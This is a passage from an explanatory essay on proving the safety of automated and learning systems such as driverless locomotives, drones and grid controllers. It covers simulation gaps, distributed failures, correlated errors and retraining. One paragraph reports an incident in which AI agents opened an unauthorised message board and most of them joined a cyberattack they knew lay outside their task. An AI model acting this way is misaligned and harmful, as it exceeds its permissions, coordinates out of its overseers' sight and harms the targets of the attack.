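Simulation can still be used after a software update, because a tester can load the new version into the same simulated yard and run all the tests again overnight. Feng and colleagues tested a second driving model in traffic they had prepared for the first, without adjusting that traffic, and still obtained an accurate estimate about a thousand times faster than with ordinary tests. According to Song and colleagues, developers also repeat their simulations after compressing a network to fit a vehicle's computer.

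If a camera is replaced, the model of the old one no longer applies. A new software version may fail in conditions that the accelerated tests seldom reach. If a component learns in service, the version driving today may differ from the one that passed last night. After any such change, it is unclear how far the old evidence still applies.

None of these advances removes the need for the model to match reality, and the value of all the other results depends on how closely it does.

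### Do simulated failures happen in reality?

A simulator that is too easy gives false confidence, because the locomotive passes tests it would fail in the yard. One that is too hard, or wrong in some other way, produces false alarms, and engineers spend their time on faults that do not exist. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms false confidence and false alarms in a review of 235 studies. It reports that failures found in simulation may only partly carry over to the physical vehicle, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system.

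Matching totals do not rule this out. Suppose a team stages the same 100 situations in a simulator and on a real track, and the locomotive fails in ten of them each time. If only six situations produce failures in both, the simulator has the correct failure rate but has missed four of the ten real failures and predicted four that did not happen on the track.

In the October assessment, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in real crash records. But the researchers had adjusted how often the simulated drivers made various mistakes until the mix of crashes resembled the real one, so the close agreement partly results from that adjustment. A model that reproduces human crashes may also be bad at predicting crashes that only a machine would have.

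They also drove a real car with Autoware on the physical track and saw similar crashes. This helps rule out errors in the car's simulated motion as the cause. It does not test the rest of the simulator, because the other vehicles were still virtual and the researchers again bypassed the sensors.

Direct comparisons between simulated and real results are fairly common in the research, but often narrow. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 132 make such a comparison. Only 61 measure more than one kind of outcome, such as both what the sensors detect and whether the vehicle crashes. In 147, the reference does not include steering, braking or the motion of the vehicle. They also count recorded data as real, so a "real" reference may not involve any new driving.

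If paired trials of 300 staged situations give the same results in the simulator and in the yard, they show only that the two disagree in less than about 1 per cent of such situations, by the same arithmetic as for missed obstacles. A simulator might report the miss rate of one in 10,000 that the shunting example required, but the trials could easily have failed to reveal a disagreement in one case in 200. To support that miss rate by comparison alone, the team would need about 30,000 paired trials, as many as it would need to test the locomotive directly.

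A simulator can therefore provide evidence beyond its own validation trials only if we have another reason to trust it. As with expert estimates, known physical laws give us reason to trust predictions about braking, but not predictions about how a neural network will respond to images.

The practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed similarly judge a simulator by whether it is good enough for a particular purpose. One that is adequate for testing how a vehicle plans its path may be unsuitable for testing its vision. Several regard vision as especially hard to simulate because shadows, reflections and the sensor's behaviour all affect the result.

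### Generated images and learned simulators

Developers increasingly use machine learning to make simulated images more realistic. In the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 41 studies use it to generate or alter sensor data or scenes. Some use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Others reconstruct a real place from recordings so that a virtual camera can move through it. One form of reconstruction, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that this method still does not reproduce materials, reflections and objects that change shape well.

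A simulated image can look right to a person and still affect a network differently from a real photograph. The useful test is to give the network both images and compare its answers, ideally including the distance at which it first recognises a person. Comparing image quality cannot replace this test. Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn that reducing a visible difference does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests would have the same outcome.

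World models go further by learning how a scene changes as well as what it looks like. Given the current situation and an action, such as braking, a world model predicts what happens next. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that realistic images may hide physical errors. For example, a generated video could show a locomotive stopping on wet rails ten metres sooner than a real one would, and still look realistic.

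Small errors can also add up as the model predicts further ahead, since each prediction starts from the previous one. An engineer who builds a simulator from physical equations can state the conditions under which those equations hold. With a learned simulator, the engineer has to assume that the training data included enough situations similar to the ones being simulated.

Wang and colleagues add that the value of such a test depends on whether the model is independent enough of the system it evaluates. Suppose a railway uses the same yard recordings to train the locomotive's vision network and the simulator. If the recordings contain no one crouching between wagons, the network may not recognise such a person, and the simulator is unlikely to generate one. The network would then do well in the tests because they leave out the same case as its training data. Training the simulator on separate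 recordings, preferably made in other yards by another team, would make this less likely.

### How regulators ask for proof

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. The rules require credible testing from manufacturers, including validated virtual test environments, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain backed the rules, which should enter into force in January 2027.

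The draft global regulation on automated driving systems required a combination of simulation, track tests and tests in real traffic, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account by the law firm Sidley. The draft relied on a general safety assurance approach instead of explicit performance figures. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* notes that the track and road tests must be credible too. This is sensible, since a staged test with a dummy is also a model of a real encounter.

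Without a fixed numerical threshold, much will depend on how strictly assessors judge each case. An assessor could reasonably ask which claim the simulator supports, which version of the simulator the manufacturer used, and in what conditions anyone has compared it with reality. The manufacturer should also report every disagreement between simulation and reality, and count false confidence separately from false alarms, because only false confidence makes a dangerous vehicle look safe.

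The rules cover road vehicles, so they do not apply to a railway's shunting locomotive. A railway could still adopt the same approach, for example by using simulation to support a claim about stopping distance, and recorded images and yard trials to support a claim that the cameras recognise people in snow.

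## What changes when the system is distributed?

Distributed systems are much harder to test because engineers often can't check each part separately and add up the results. Even if every controller is safe on its own, the system can be dangerous when they operate together.

Suppose two automated locomotives share a switch, and each claims it and drives on unless the other's latest radio message has already claimed it. A locomotive alone in the yard will never have a conflict under this rule. But if messages take a second to arrive and both locomotives check within a second of each other, both find the switch free and drive onto it. If each crosses the switch r times an hour at random moments and the delay is d hours, this happens about 2r²d times an hour. With ten crossings an hour each and a one-second delay, that is once every 18 hours. Cutting the delay to a hundredth of a second still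 leaves a conflict every 1,800 hours, which is more than 500 times the SIL 2 limit unless something else stops the locomotives.

Delay can also make a system oscillate. Suppose the power stations in a small grid all measure the same shortage, and each raises its output by 80 per cent of that shortage before seeing what the others have done. The table shows the remaining shortage in megawatts, with a minus sign for a surplus.

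| Stations correcting | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Two | 10 | −6 | 3.6 | −2.2 | 1.3 |
| Three | 10 | −14 | 19.6 | −27.4 | 38.4 |

One station removes the shortage quickly, and two overshoot but settle. With three, the swings grow until something disconnects. An engineer who tested every station alone and then every pair would have found nothing wrong. Giving each station a smaller share of the correction solves the problem, but the right share depends on how many stations are connected.

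### Two metro collisions

Railways normally avoid the conflict at the switch by leaving the decision to one computer that keeps track of every train in its area. In 2019, two metro trains collided in Hong Kong during tests of a new signalling system of this kind. EMSD, the government department that investigated, found that the area had a main controller and two backups. The second backup received only part of the main controller's data. Because of a programming error, it had no data for a crossover, a track that connects two parallel ones. After control passed to it, the system let two trains onto the crossover at once.

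The second backup was not part of the supplier's standard design. EMSD found that the supplier had neither fully covered it in the risk assessment nor simulated it as far as possible before the tests on the line. No number of test runs with the main controller in charge could have exposed the error.

Inconsistent information can cause collisions, as it did between two trains in Singapore in November 2017. According to Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision*, a faulty signalling circuit removed a software protection from a stationary train. The train behind then detected it as a three-car train, although it had six cars, and miscalculated the distance. Khaw (2018) told parliament in *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* that the protection switched off only if certain failures occurred in a specific sequence. The supplier had not anticipated this, and neither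 the drivers nor the control centre knew it was possible.

During the collision at Joo Koon station, the line was running its old and new signalling systems at the same time. *Causes for Joo Koon station Hong Kong MTR incidents different*, from Singapore's Land Transport Authority, attributes the collision to the interface between them. The authority separated the two systems immediately after the collision.

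Both collisions happened without a neural network, so freezing a model does not remove this kind of risk. The Singapore case also shows a limit of fault injection. A team that knows of ten possible faults can inject each one alone in ten tests, but covering every ordered sequence of three different faults would take 720 tests, and every sequence of four would take 5,040.

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents and related control systems. They point out that engineers have long tested parts together as well as separately, but only over a limited set of interactions. In systems that plan, remember and use other software, failures often come from how the parts work together, and there are many more possible interactions.

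### Links that come and go

Shubinsky and colleagues say that changing connections make automatic train operation harder to prove safe, but they don't say which connections. In a shunting yard, for example, connections change when a locomotive passes from one trackside camera to the next, when a row of wagons blocks its radio, or when the remote operator turns to another screen.

Ten units form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If the link between each pair either works or fails, there are 2⁴⁵, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, possible patterns of working and failed links. Testing every pattern at one per second would take about 1.1 million years.

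If the units are interchangeable, it makes no difference which one has lost its link, so only about 12 million distinct patterns remain, and these would take 139 days. Locomotives in different parts of a yard are not interchangeable, so the full figure applies to them. A link can also fail in one direction only, and counting each direction separately gives 2⁹⁰ patterns, or about 10²⁷. The pattern may even change halfway through a manoeuvre.

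A better approach is to design the system so that most patterns of lost links do not matter. If every locomotive stops whenever it loses a link it needs, the team only has to show that each one detects the loss and stops in time. At 25 km/h, a locomotive travels about 7 metres for every second it takes to detect the loss.

That solution depends on having a safe state to fall back on. A stationary locomotive in a yard is usually safe, but a power station that shuts down because its data link has failed makes a shortage worse.

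### Shared resources and neighbours that learn

Parts of a system can affect one another without exchanging messages when they share a limited resource. Suppose one operator watches five locomotives and needs a minute to deal with each alert. On a clear day each locomotive raises two alerts an hour, so the operator is busy a sixth of the time. In heavy snow each raises twelve an hour, which leaves the operator no spare time. Alerts begin to queue, and a locomotive may wait many minutes for an answer. A trial with one locomotive and one operator would not reveal these delays, even in snow.

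Software agents have similar problems. *Worse Together* (2026) studied teams in which each person had their own AI agent, and found that this arrangement can itself create coordination problems that matter for safety. In programming, for example, such agents share computers and the queue for merging changes into a common program. Appointing one agent as leader can help, but systems that arise without a common plan may have no leader.

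If the units also learn, each unit's environment changes as the others change their behaviour. Suppose locomotive A learns from months of experience that locomotive B always gives way at a certain switch, and starts to approach it faster. B then learns from its own data that waiting there delays it, and gives way less often. Both have adapted sensibly to what they observed, but A built up its good record when B still gave way every time.

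Periodic retraining causes a milder version of the same problem. If ten units each receive a new model once a month, on different days, some unit changes about every three days. Even running round the clock, the ten units then collect only about 720 hours between them with any one combination of models. Butler and Finelli made an earlier version of their argument against testing for very low failure rates in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). They note there that a system whose chance of failure varies over time needs even more testing than one with a constant chance, because testers would have to estimate that chance separately for every moment of interest. Research on whether evidence stays valid over time is sparse. Mirto and colleagues classed only 14 of their 262 papers as mainly about this question.

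Behaviour can also spread through messages without any change to the models. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes a hacking incident in which one AI agent opened an unauthorised message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 90 per cent of the agents active there joined a cyberattack, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Those agents could send each other anything, whereas locomotives that exchange only positions, speeds and claims to a switch cannot pass on instructions in this way. This is a good reason to keep the locomotives' messages that simple.

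### How much does a second channel help?

Distribution has an advantage too, since one part can cover for another. Suppose a locomotive has two channels, each with its own camera, computer and connection to the brakes, and either can stop it. If each fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ in any hour and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Two mediocre channels would then make an excellent system. But suppose that 5 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as heavy snow. The probability becomes

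0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

This is 500 times higher than the first figure and five times the SIL 2 limit. Almost all of it comes from the shared causes, so reducing the channels' independent failures would hardly help. Adding a third channel would hardly help either if the same snow disabled it. To meet the SIL 2 limit, the railway would have to keep the shared causes below 1 per cent of failures.

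It can be reasonable to assume that hardware components fail independently when they wear out. Butler and Finelli accept this assumption for components that have separate housings and power supplies and good shielding from their surroundings. But every copy of a program contains the same design mistakes, so engineers tried having separate teams write several versions from the same specification, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Swedish State Railways ran two such programs side by side to control switches and signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red whenever the two disagreed.

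### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared their answers with those of another, very thoroughly tested program.

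Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 inputs on which two or more failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one version. Four programmers assumed that they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Some parts of the task were probably easy to get wrong. Similar teaching does not explain the shared faults, because they involved both universities.

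In the published counts, one version failed on average on about 700 of the million inputs, and two versions picked at random failed together on about 13. Adding a second version therefore made failure about 50 times rarer, but if the versions had failed independently, it would have been almost 2,000 times rarer.

The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and nearly all the programmers were inexperienced. Knight and Leveson warn that the result might not apply to other tasks, and they do not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method criticized the study, but Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed its conclusion.

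### Why testing cannot confirm independence

The students' programs failed often enough for the researchers to see them fail together, which would be much harder with more reliable channels. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times higher. A test lasting 100 years would still have a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. The testers might take this as proof that the versions are independent, but at these failure rates an experiment can only refute independence.

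The argument is less severe at SIL 2, but showing that the channels fail independently saves no testing time there either. To be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of a channel's failures are shared, the railway would have to observe about 300 failures and find that none were shared. At one failure every 10,000 hours, this would take three million hours, the same time needed to demonstrate the SIL 2 limit directly for the whole system.

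A test team can save time by creating the conditions most likely to disable both channels, such as snow or a power cut. But as with fault injection, the team can create only the conditions it has thought of.

### Shared mistakes in networks and cameras

Neural networks that learn from the same data can share mistakes even if their designs differ. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same Californian housing data and found strongly correlated errors, including between two different neural networks. A railway that buys its onboard and trackside neural networks from two suppliers gains less safety than it may expect if both suppliers trained them on the same pictures.

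Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more mistakes if they come from the same developer or have the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, so a second model may become less useful as a check as models improve. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the study puts the usual figure for human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

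These results also matter for ordinary control software. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again because language models have made it much easier to write extra versions of a program. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the 27 students' programs did.

Cameras can fail together even if their networks have nothing in common. Suppose the onboard and trackside cameras each miss one person in 1,000 in clear weather and one in five in fog, and that there is fog 2 per cent of the time. Suppose also that, within each kind of weather, the two cameras fail independently. Each camera then misses about 0.5 per cent of people overall. Multiplying the two overall rates suggests that both cameras miss the same person about once in 40,000 encounters. The true figure is about once in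 1,250, because both cameras miss far more people in fog.

Shubinsky and colleagues propose regularly comparing onboard and trackside cameras, which treats the two as independent. The comparison works well when one camera breaks, but it fails when fog hides a person from both, because both then indicate that the track is clear.

Another of their proposals offers better protection against fog. Signals, masts and cabinets stand at known positions beside the track, so the locomotive can keep checking whether it detects them from the expected distance. If it does not, visibility is poor or a camera has failed, and the locomotive can slow down. The check does not help when both networks miss a person in clear weather.

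### Can engineers add up checks on the parts?

Compositional checking means using checks on a system's parts to establish that the whole system is safe. Franco and Gershenson prove that this cannot work if each part is checked only in isolation. In their example, one agent sends a number and stops. Another does something dangerous if it receives its own secret number, and otherwise does nothing. Each agent is harmless alone, but together they are dangerous if the first sends the second's secret number.

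Suppose one sender sends 1 and the other sends 2, while one receiver reacts to 1 and the other reacts to 2. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list of approved agents must include all four to allow both safe pairs. The list would then also allow the unsafe pair of sender 1 and receiver 1, so no list of individual agents can be right about every combination.

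Checking pairs is not always enough either, as the example of the three power stations showed. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a related result for agents that can combine their abilities. If a dangerous outcome requires two abilities at once, a model that records only which single abilities lead to which others cannot represent it.

These proofs show that checks on parts cannot guarantee safety in general, but such checks may still work for a particular system whose parts interact in limited ways. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tested such checks on simulated drones that move on a 20-by-20 grid and have learned to send each other messages. They replaced each drone's neural network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that matched the network's action about 98 per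 cent of the time. A program could then calculate the probability that any given pair of drones would collide during a run of up to 200 steps.

The chance of at least one collision cannot exceed the sum of the chances for all pairs:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(i and j collide)

| Drones | Pairs | Sum over pairs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.10%, calculated for all three together |
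| 7 | 21 | 0.41% | 0.38%, from simulation |
| 10 | 45 | about 1.35% | none |

The sum is only slightly too high for three and seven drones. The figure for ten is an extrapolation that assumes a risk of 0.03 per cent for each pair. It exceeds Farooq and Iqbal's limit of 1 per cent, so the method could reject a team whose true risk is acceptable. The sum for ten would be 0.88 per cent, and the team would pass, if each pair had the average risk found in the team of seven, about 0.02 per cent. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of drones, so the method will reject large teams unless each pair is extremely safe. Farooq and Iqbal suggest checking groups of nearby drones together and then combining the groups.

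The sum is an upper limit only if the estimates for the pairs are right. How two drones behave depends on the others around them, and the researchers modelled this from 1,000 simulated runs. They put the worst accumulated error for 21 pairs at 1.68 percentage points and write that the total would still be well below 1 per cent, which cannot be right because the error alone is larger than that.

Applying the results for the decision trees to the original neural networks also relies on simulation. For five drones, the collision risk was 0.3 per cent with the trees and 0.2 per cent with the networks. The guaranteed upper limit on the collision probability, which allows for every possible disagreement between tree and network, is above 4, so it guarantees nothing, since no probability can exceed 1.

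The study is therefore good evidence that adding up the risks for each pair can work for small teams when the danger is a collision between two units. It does not cover units that keep learning, because the drones' networks were fixed. The risks are also far above railway targets. Even if each run lasted an hour, 0.3 per cent would be 3,000 times the SIL 2 limit.

Farooq and Iqbal mention contracts as a way to make such checks less cautious for larger teams. A contract states what each unit may assume about the others and what it must guarantee in return. For example, a drone might guarantee that when it is within three squares of another, it sends a warning at least 90 per cent of the time. Engineers can then check each unit against its contract, and if a unit changes but its contract stays the same, they need to recheck only that unit.

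The contract for the two locomotives at the switch might be that neither enters without permission from a single controller, and that the controller never gives permission to both. The argument then depends on whether the controller can avoid giving permission to both in every state, including after a backup has taken over. In Hong Kong, the backup could not, because it had no data for the crossover.

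## What is old evidence worth after the algorithm changes?

Failure-free hours count only for an unchanged system in unchanged conditions, so the count restarts at zero when a railway installs a new version.

The fleet of 500 locomotives collects 2.5 million hours a year, which is almost enough for the SIL 2 limit. If the railway retrains the vision network every month, each version runs for only about 208,000 hours. At 95 per cent confidence, this supports a λ below 3.0/208,000, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1.

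| Time between new versions | Fleet hours per version | λ supported at 95% | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 6,800 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | none |
| One month | 208,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | none |
| Three months | 625,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| One year | 2.5 million | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Fifteen months | 3.1 million | 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |

The evidence also comes late, because the railway has the full 208,000 hours only on the day it replaces the version.

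If the railway adds up the hours of all twelve versions, a failure-free year still shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that their average λ was below 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Waymo's crash rates are averages of this kind. But one version may have been much worse than the average, and this bound does not apply to the thirteenth.

Learning in service is the extreme case. If each locomotive adjusts its own parameters every night, each version runs on only one locomotive for one day, about 14 hours of work. A day without failures supports only the claim that the locomotive has a dangerous failure less often than about once every four and a half hours. If the parameters change after every image, no version lasts long enough to accumulate any hours of operation.

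Most changes are small, so it seems wasteful to treat each version as entirely new. How much of the old record the railway can still use as evidence depends on how likely a change is to make the system worse.

### How learning can remove a safe behaviour

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of parameters. Training on new images of snow adjusts these parameters to reduce errors in snow. If the training data contain no images of fog, this can increase errors in fog without affecting the training score. Researchers call a large increase of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

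In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how further training changed the test results of two networks that plan a car's path. They treated each network as already in service and trained it further on seven groups of real traffic recordings, one after another. Before and after this training, each network drove through the same 56 simulated scenarios, each 20 seconds long. To pass, the car had to avoid causing a collision, stay on the road in the right direction and make some progress.

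| Planner and type of update | Passed before | Lost | Gained | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all parameters | 32 | 19 | 4 | 17 |
| PlanTF, small added part only | 32 | 12 | 4 | 24 |
| PlanTF, added part and old examples | 32 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| PlanTF, added part and restricted changes | 32 | 9 | 3 | 26 |
| Diffusion Planner, all parameters | 48 | 14 | 3 | 37 |
| Diffusion Planner, small added part only | 48 | 28 | 2 | 22 |
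| Diffusion Planner, added part and old examples | 48 | 1 | 2 | 49 |
| Diffusion Planner, added part and restricted changes | 48 | 1 | 3 | 50 |

The small added part contains less than 2 per cent of the network's parameters, and the rest stay frozen. Mixing in stored examples from earlier groups and blocking changes that would affect how the network handles earlier inputs both helped the two planners. But even the two updates that gained more scenarios than they lost did not measurably improve the planner. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, every updated version tested scored below the original.

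The last row also shows why a total is not enough. The planner passed three scenarios it had previously failed, but failed one it had previously passed. In a yard, that one might be the scenario with a person on the track. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends keeping a set of old test cases and repeating them for every version, because a net gain can hide new failures.

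A test that takes less computing than simulation compares the planned path with the path a human driver took in the recording. PlanTF scored better than its original version on this test after 6 of 12 training runs, but it drove worse in simulation after all 12. A developer who relied on the path comparison would have released some of these versions as improvements.

Even the order of the data mattered. When only the small added part was trained, the Diffusion Planner's driving score fell from 0.82 to 0.32. With the same groups of data in reverse order, it fell only to 0.78.

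The experiment imitates a series of updates by splitting existing recordings into groups and training on one group at a time, which is a harsh way to update a network. Training on all seven groups together recovered much of the loss but did not beat the original. A railway that keeps its old images and retrains on the whole archive should therefore lose less than most rows of the table show.

Other driving networks show similar losses. *H2C* (2025) tested a network that predicts where road users will go. Its miss rate on the first set of traffic data rose from about 22 per cent to 29 per cent after it learned a second set, and to 50 per cent after a third. *MindDrive* (2025) trained a network to drive by trial and error in simulation. The network successfully completed 55 per cent of its test routes after two rounds of training but only 45 per cent after more rounds, a drop the researchers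 attribute to forgetting.

Protecting old skills does not guarantee safety. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, trained simulated running robots that had to stay below a speed limit and occasionally lost the use of a joint. A learning method that limits changes to parameters that mattered in earlier conditions failed to keep the robots below the limit. Another method, designed to respect the limit, lost what it had learned in earlier conditions.

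A larger study by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, found that existing methods generally fail to do both. The test was lenient because the learning program received a signal whenever conditions changed, and the robots had to stay within the limits only on average.

### When the surroundings change

Freezing the model prevents forgetting, but the data can still change. Engineers call this drift. It affects λ because the overall rate is an average over conditions:

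λ = Σ pₖ λₖ

where pₖ is the share of time spent in condition k and λₖ is the dangerous failure rate in that condition. Suppose a locomotive has a λ of 10⁻⁵ in snow and 10⁻⁷ otherwise. With two weeks of snow a year its overall λ is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, within SIL 2. With four months of snow it is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, outside SIL 2, although nobody has touched the software.

A controller can also cause drift, even by behaving safely, because its actions determine which data it collects. A locomotive that brakes early for people will record few close-up images of them. If the railway retrains the network mainly on recent recordings, the new version may be worse at recognising someone who suddenly steps out from between two wagons.

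Automatic labelling can create another feedback loop. If the railway uses the network's own detections as labels for the next round of training, a person the network missed goes into the data as empty track. Wang and colleagues also warn that errors can persist through feedback and updates.

Power grids provide a measured example of both kinds of drift. A grid should survive the loss of any single line without overloading another. Calculating the effect of every outage takes too long to repeat after each control decision, so operators use a quick approximation and skip the full calculation for outages that look harmless. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) sets an error budget under which at most 15 per cent of the skipped outages may cause an overload.

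He first used past data to choose the threshold for skipping an outage. As the load on the grid grew, the share of errors rose to between 50 and 86 per cent on two of three test grids. He then tried a threshold that adapts continually to its recent errors. This reduced the share of errors, but it still exceeded the budget on the same two grids. On the largest grid, the share could not get below about 50 per cent, because the approximation gave no warning for nearly all the outages that would cause an overload. Those outages had the same score as harmless ones, so moving the threshold could not separate them.

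In another test, Manoharan kept the loads the same and replaced the usual way of running the grid with a controller that minimised cost. The share of outages that would cause an overload rose from 30 to 61 per cent. The old threshold again exceeded its budget, though only slightly, at 16.6 per cent. The new controller was an ordinary optimisation program, but a learned controller could shift the data in the same way.

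Adaptation can work better when the change is visible in the data. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) found in simulations that fixed safety limits reduced violations but remained vulnerable to strong changes. Limits that adapted to current and predicted conditions produced the fewest violations.

Manoharan's remedy is to collect fresh evidence after each control decision. His method runs the full calculation for a random sample of outages and uses the results to determine which others it can skip. With the new controller, this kept errors at 4.3 per cent but required the full calculation for 84 per cent of outages.

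The method suits a grid because the permitted overload rate is high and a trusted calculation supplies the right answer. Fifteen sampled outages without an overload are enough to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that the overload rate is below 15 per cent. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million, with the same confidence, would take 2.3 million samples without a failure. The railway also has no calculation that can establish whether a person was really on the track.

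### Discard the old evidence, keep it or weight it

The strictest policy is to discard all evidence from before the change. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, describe this as the position of IEC 61508, which accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this policy too severe because a small change can ruin a system but rarely does.

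The opposite policy is to add all the old hours to the new ones. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is valid if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, but few assessors can be certain of that about a retrained network.

An assessor can also take a position between these two policies and give the old evidence some weight, depending on how sure they are that the change did no harm. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) shows how to do this with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which gives the lowest confidence compatible with the assessor's beliefs. In the paper's example, a self-driving car has operated in a city in autumn and winter, and the assessor wants to know whether it is safe enough there in spring and summer. The software stays the same in this example, and the paper leaves software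 updates to later work.

The assessor wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios, and starts with three beliefs:

- The assessor is 80 per cent sure that the car fails in no more than one in 10,000 scenarios in winter.
- The assessor is equally sure of this for summer.
- The assessor is 90 per cent sure that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.

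The third belief is based on the weather and traffic. Difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of the total in winter and 9 per cent in summer. These shares support the belief, but no formula turns them into 90 per cent, so that figure is still a judgement.

Many combinations of winter and summer failure rates fit these beliefs. The method searches all of them for the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the observed failure-free scenarios. Salako and colleagues had already worked out the general form of this worst case. With the numbers above, it consists of four possibilities:

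| Probability | Failures in winter | Failures in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | always | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | never | just over 1 in 1,000 |

A single success in winter rules out the possibility that the car always fails in winter. A car that did would have been safe in summer, so ruling it out slightly lowers confidence in the summer claim, from 80 to 78 per cent. Further winter successes make it less likely that the car is bad in both seasons, so confidence rises again. But they also make it more likely that the car never fails in winter, and in this worst case such a car is not safe enough in summer. Without any summer driving, confidence therefore peaks at about 83 per cent after 2,200 winter scenarios and falls to 72 per cent after 10,000.

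Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. They also report that the winter scenarios raise confidence from 84.4 to 89.9 per cent when added to 200 failure-free summer scenarios. These percentages look too high to be lower limits, because the four possibilities in the table satisfy all three beliefs and give only 82.7 and 84.7 per cent. With those four possibilities, the winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones. By either estimate, the old evidence is worth less than a fifth as much as the same amount of new evidence.

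### When the software changes

Earlier papers do cover new software. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues considered replacing a program with one that engineers believe is better. Zhao and colleagues then worked out how much testing a new version of a self-driving car needs when the old one has a good record.

In their example, the assessor was 90 per cent sure before any road tests that the old version's rate of fatal accidents was a hundred times lower than human drivers'. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the old version is at least as safe as a human driver. The middle column of the table shows how many more miles the new version must drive without a death to support the same claim. The right-hand column applies the formula to the locomotives, again assuming that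 the assessor starts out 90 per cent sure that λ is no higher than 10⁻⁷ and wants to be 95 per cent sure that it is within the SIL 2 limit.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Cars: new miles after 69 million old ones | Fleet: new hours after 830,000 old ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 240,000 (5 weeks) |
| 80% | 170 million | 2.2 million (10 months) |

One per cent of doubt requires five weeks of running by the fleet, so a railway that retrains monthly would replace each version before it finished the test.

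If the assessor is only 80 per cent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more testing than the old one did. This is because the assessor had direct reasons for trusting the old version, such as checks on its safety subsystems, and has not stated any for the new one. If those checks also apply to the new version, the assessor can include them, which reduces the testing needed.

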